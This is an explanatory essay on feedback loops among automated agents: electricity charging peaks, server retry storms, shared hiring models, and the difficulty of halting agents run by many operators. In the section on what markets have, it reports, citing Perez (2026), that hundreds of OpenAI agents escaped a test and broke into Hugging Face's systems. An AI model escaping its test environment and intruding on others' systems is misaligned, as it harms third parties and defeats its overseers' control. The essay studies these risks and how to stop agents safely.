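The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems interact, lists "destabilising dynamics" among the dangers in its report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). It uses the term for systems that adapt in response to one another and so produce dangerous feedback loops. Portfolio insurers adapted only in the simplest sense, by responding to a price that the others had moved, but that was enough for a loop. An event like that of 1987 needs four conditions, which extend those for a fragile market to settings without a market price:

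- All the agents respond to the same quantity, such as a price or a server's response time.
- They all draw on the same limited capacity.
- Their actions make the quantity worse, which leads them to act again.
- They do this faster than anyone else can step in.

If only the third condition is missing, agents can still overload something by acting at the same moment, but the overload does not cause further overload.

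| Case | Shared quantity | Limited capacity | Do the agents' actions make it worse? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurance in 1987 | Share prices | Money ready to buy shares | Yes | Minutes to days |
| Cars and batteries that charge when power is cheap | Electricity price | Local transformers | They raise the price, which discourages more charging | Hours |
| Programs that repeat failed requests | Whether a server replies | The server | Yes | Seconds |
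| Screening of applicants with one model | Each applicant's score | Jobs or loans | No | Days or weeks |

### Cars that charge in the same cheap hour

Some households pay an electricity price that changes every hour, and software charges their car or home battery when power is cheapest. If every car on a street starts charging at 2 a.m., they may draw more power than the local transformer can carry.

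Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, simulated 100 German households that share a transformer. Without electric cars, the households drew 143 kilowatts in their busiest hours, on winter evenings. Fifty cars charging together at 11 kilowatts each add 550 kilowatts. When prices did not react to the charging, the peak rose by 260 per cent, even after allowing for the extra electricity the cars used.

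But if millions of cars all charge in the cheapest hour, they will raise the wholesale price in that hour, so some should charge at another time. When Hirth included this effect, the peak rose by only 5 per cent. Hirth's simulation of home batteries, in *The overlooked price feedback* (2026), gave a similar result, with the peak rising by 83 per cent when prices were fixed and falling by 6 per cent when they reacted. This feedback works in the opposite direction to that of 1987, because charging raises the price, which discourages further charging.

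Of the 38 simulations of car charging that Hirth reviewed, 34 used fixed prices, so they probably exaggerate the danger of new peaks in demand. But five of six field studies also found new peaks. In a British trial of home batteries, the average household's demand peaked at 2 a.m., about 40 per cent above the old evening peak. The tariff set the same cheap hours every night, so the price could not rise when the batteries charged.

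Hirth's reassuring result also assumes that electricity retailers correctly predict when their customers will charge, and bid for power accordingly. Paying extra when they buy too little gives them a reason to do so, but Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that they don't yet. Like the market timers in Grossman's model, retailers can prepare only for demand they foresee.

Even good predictions may not keep identical batteries from all charging at the same time. Suppose electricity is slightly cheaper at 2 a.m. than at 3 a.m., so every battery charges at 2. Retailers who foresee this bid up the price for 2 a.m., and every battery moves to 3. Hirth explains that charging can jump back and forth like this without settling.

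The same pattern appears in the El Farol problem, which is about a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. If everyone expects a quiet night, everyone goes, so the bar is crowded. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that language-model agents coordinate no better than simple programs in such situations. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), seven agents competed for a resource with room for between one and six of them. Overload almost disappeared when there was plenty of room. The models in that experiment were tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how well today's agents would coordinate.

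The national price does little to protect a street with unusually many cars or batteries, because it does not reflect the load on that street's transformer. *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks in the local grid* (2026) derives the size of the peak. If prices are fixed, the peak equals the other demand in the cheapest hour plus the full power of every battery. If prices react, the batteries' contribution grows with the square root of local storage, so quadrupling the storage only doubles their contribution.

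Staggering the cheap periods and limiting the power each home can draw would both help. *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets* (2026), a study of customers who try to avoid the busiest hour, finds that new peaks are less of a problem when customers follow varied strategies and have more hours to choose from. Most cars can wait to charge, since an 11-kilowatt charger replaces the energy used in a typical day's driving in under an hour.

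Agents that trade electricity could repeat the events of 1987 more closely. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how trading programs might buy after an optimistic forecast, attract others that follow rising prices, and generate news reports that bring in still more buyers. This scenario is not backed by measurements, and it takes place in a financial market, although the product traded is electricity.

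### Requests that keep a server down

When a program gets no reply from a server, it usually sends its request again. This is sensible for one program, but repeated requests from thousands of programs can keep a server overloaded after the original fault is gone. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls such "retry storms" a common source of outages in cloud computing.

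Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. A short fault leaves a long queue, so every reply comes too late, and each program sends its request three more times before giving up. The server now receives 320 requests a second. It works at full speed, but mostly on requests whose senders have stopped waiting, and the queue keeps growing.

All four conditions hold here, which makes this the closest match to 1987. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) distinguishes the shock that starts an overload from the effect that sustains it. The Brady Commission similarly separated the news that started the 1987 fall from the selling that followed. The programs don't need to contain any AI, and they only need to share a rule about when to retry.

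Many AI agents are exposed to this problem because they send requests to a model on another company's servers. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tests what happens when programs switch from a failed AI provider to a backup. In one case, 100 connections switch at once to a backup that accepts, for example, 15 requests a minute. The backup rejects most of them, and the rejected connections all wait exactly two seconds before trying again. During the tests, this kind of loop crashed the software that managed the connections.

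The known remedy is to make each program wait a random time. In this example, the backup needs almost seven minutes to serve 100 requests at 15 a minute, so random delays of a few seconds are too short. The delays must also get longer after each failure. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of such faults, recommends this combination, though its evidence comes from the same tests.

Good timing can even make retries helpful. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 coding agents that shared an AI service. Three crashed, although the service could have handled all 11 one after another. In tests with 5 to 50 agents, 72 to 100 per cent failed when they competed without coordination, but at most 18 per cent failed when a scheduling program managed their requests. The scheduler's most useful function was retrying failed requests for the agents.

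Random delays are easier to introduce here than varied selling rules are in finance. A program that sends its request when fewer others do is more likely to get a reply, so its owner benefits directly. The drawback is usually a short wait, whereas a portfolio insurer who waits to sell may end up below the floor.

The limited capacity can also be people's time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day. The cars can treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes send the company a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo explains in *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a surge of these requests delayed its replies and added to congestion. It does not report that the congestion led to more requests, so this may have been a long queue without a feedback loop.

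### Rejected by every employer

Employers and lenders that screen applicants with the same model share its mistakes. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a fifth of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is about one in ten million. If they all use the same model, it is one in five. The average number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, but with a shared model all ten employers wrongly reject the same people.

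Sharing a hiring algorithm can also hurt employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that two firms may hire worse people on average when they use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the methods they would otherwise use.

For example, suppose three people apply to two firms, which choose one after the other, and only one applicant is good. A shared algorithm ranks the good applicant first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent, so one of the firms hires that person 80 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that each firm has its own method, which ranks the good applicant first only 55 per cent of the time and otherwise second or third with equal chances. The good applicant then gets a job about 85 per cent of the time, because the second firm may notice a good applicant the first one missed.

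Variety is not always better. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, find that different algorithms use information better than a single shared one, provided the shared one is only about as good as each of the others. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that in one model of hiring, a shared algorithm poses no grave risk to overall welfare. But the loss can be small overall and still be severe for the few people whom every employer rejects.

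Hiring models that share an error can do serious harm, but they don't cause a crash, because rejecting one applicant does not lower the next applicant's score. A feedback loop could form if the models count a long time without work against someone, but it would take months, leaving time to correct the error.

In hiring, staggering decisions doesn't help, because a model that rejects an application on Monday will reject it again on Thursday. Using different models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kohli found the reverse for trading agents, where spreading out trades reduced ordinary forced selling and adding AI providers made no difference to it. But changing supplier may not help much in hiring either. Kim and others found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that language models often give the same wrong answers, and they warn that hiring systems could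 systematically shut applicants out.

Firms can also use the same scores in different ways. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that this can greatly improve results, because firms that all interview the top scorers compete for the same few people. A firm that expects this competition could interview some applicants who scored just below the top.

### What markets have and most other settings lack

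A falling share price eventually attracts buyers, but outsiders have no reason to help when a server slows down. The server's owner must have spare capacity ready or turn requests away. Electricity is a partial exception because its wholesale price spreads demand over the night.

Markets also keep detailed records of trades, which investigators relied on after the crashes of 1987 and 2010. Agents that act across the internet may leave no such records. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

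Finally, an exchange can stop all trading on it. An organisation that runs every agent in a system has similar control, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that it loses this control once its agents deal with those of other organisations. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents.

### Stopping agents that belong to many operators

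An agent may depend on one company's model, another's software and a third's computers. Perez explains that each company can stop only its own part, and activity may continue elsewhere.

A stop can also affect far more people than intended. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. A stop like this cuts off all of a model's users, including harmless ones, but does not affect people who use a competitor's model. It could also cause an overload elsewhere if programs that lose one provider all switch to the same backup.

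When an exchange halts, each trade has either happened or not, and investors keep what they own. An agent halted mid-task may have cancelled a customer's flight without booking the replacement. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, which operators shut down in a fixed order because a sudden loss of power can cause the accident they want to prevent. A halted agent can also leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has sent, and someone has to deal with each of them.

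Two stoppages of driverless cars show why it matters whether the cars stop in an orderly way. Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 of Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, many in the middle of the road. Police blamed a "system failure". *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) says that passengers waited for hours and that videos showed other vehicles had hit some of the cars from behind, though police reported no injuries. During the San Francisco power cut, by contrast, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive reports. Waymo could do this because it controlled its whole fleet.

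Laws give little guidance on how to stop agents that have many owners. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. It does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. Perez examined 40 laws and other AI governance documents and found binding rules on stopping in only seven. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI. Nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases kept for analysis. Where a stop had been possible in principle, cases involving agents mostly lacked a technical way to stop them, while cases such as biased risk scoring mostly lacked someone with clear legal authority to do so.

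*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for a controlled economy of AI agents. They would start with higher transaction costs or limits on how many requests particular agents can send, and could end with a pause on all non-essential activity. Slowing agents down is less disruptive than stopping them, and gives people time to step in. But a limit on requests set off the loop in *ContinuityBench*, because every rejected program retried at the same moment. A full pause can cause the same problem when it ends, if all the agents resume their unfinished work together. Operators therefore also have to plan the restart, by giving agents random starting times or, as Waymo did with its cars, by moving them in waves.
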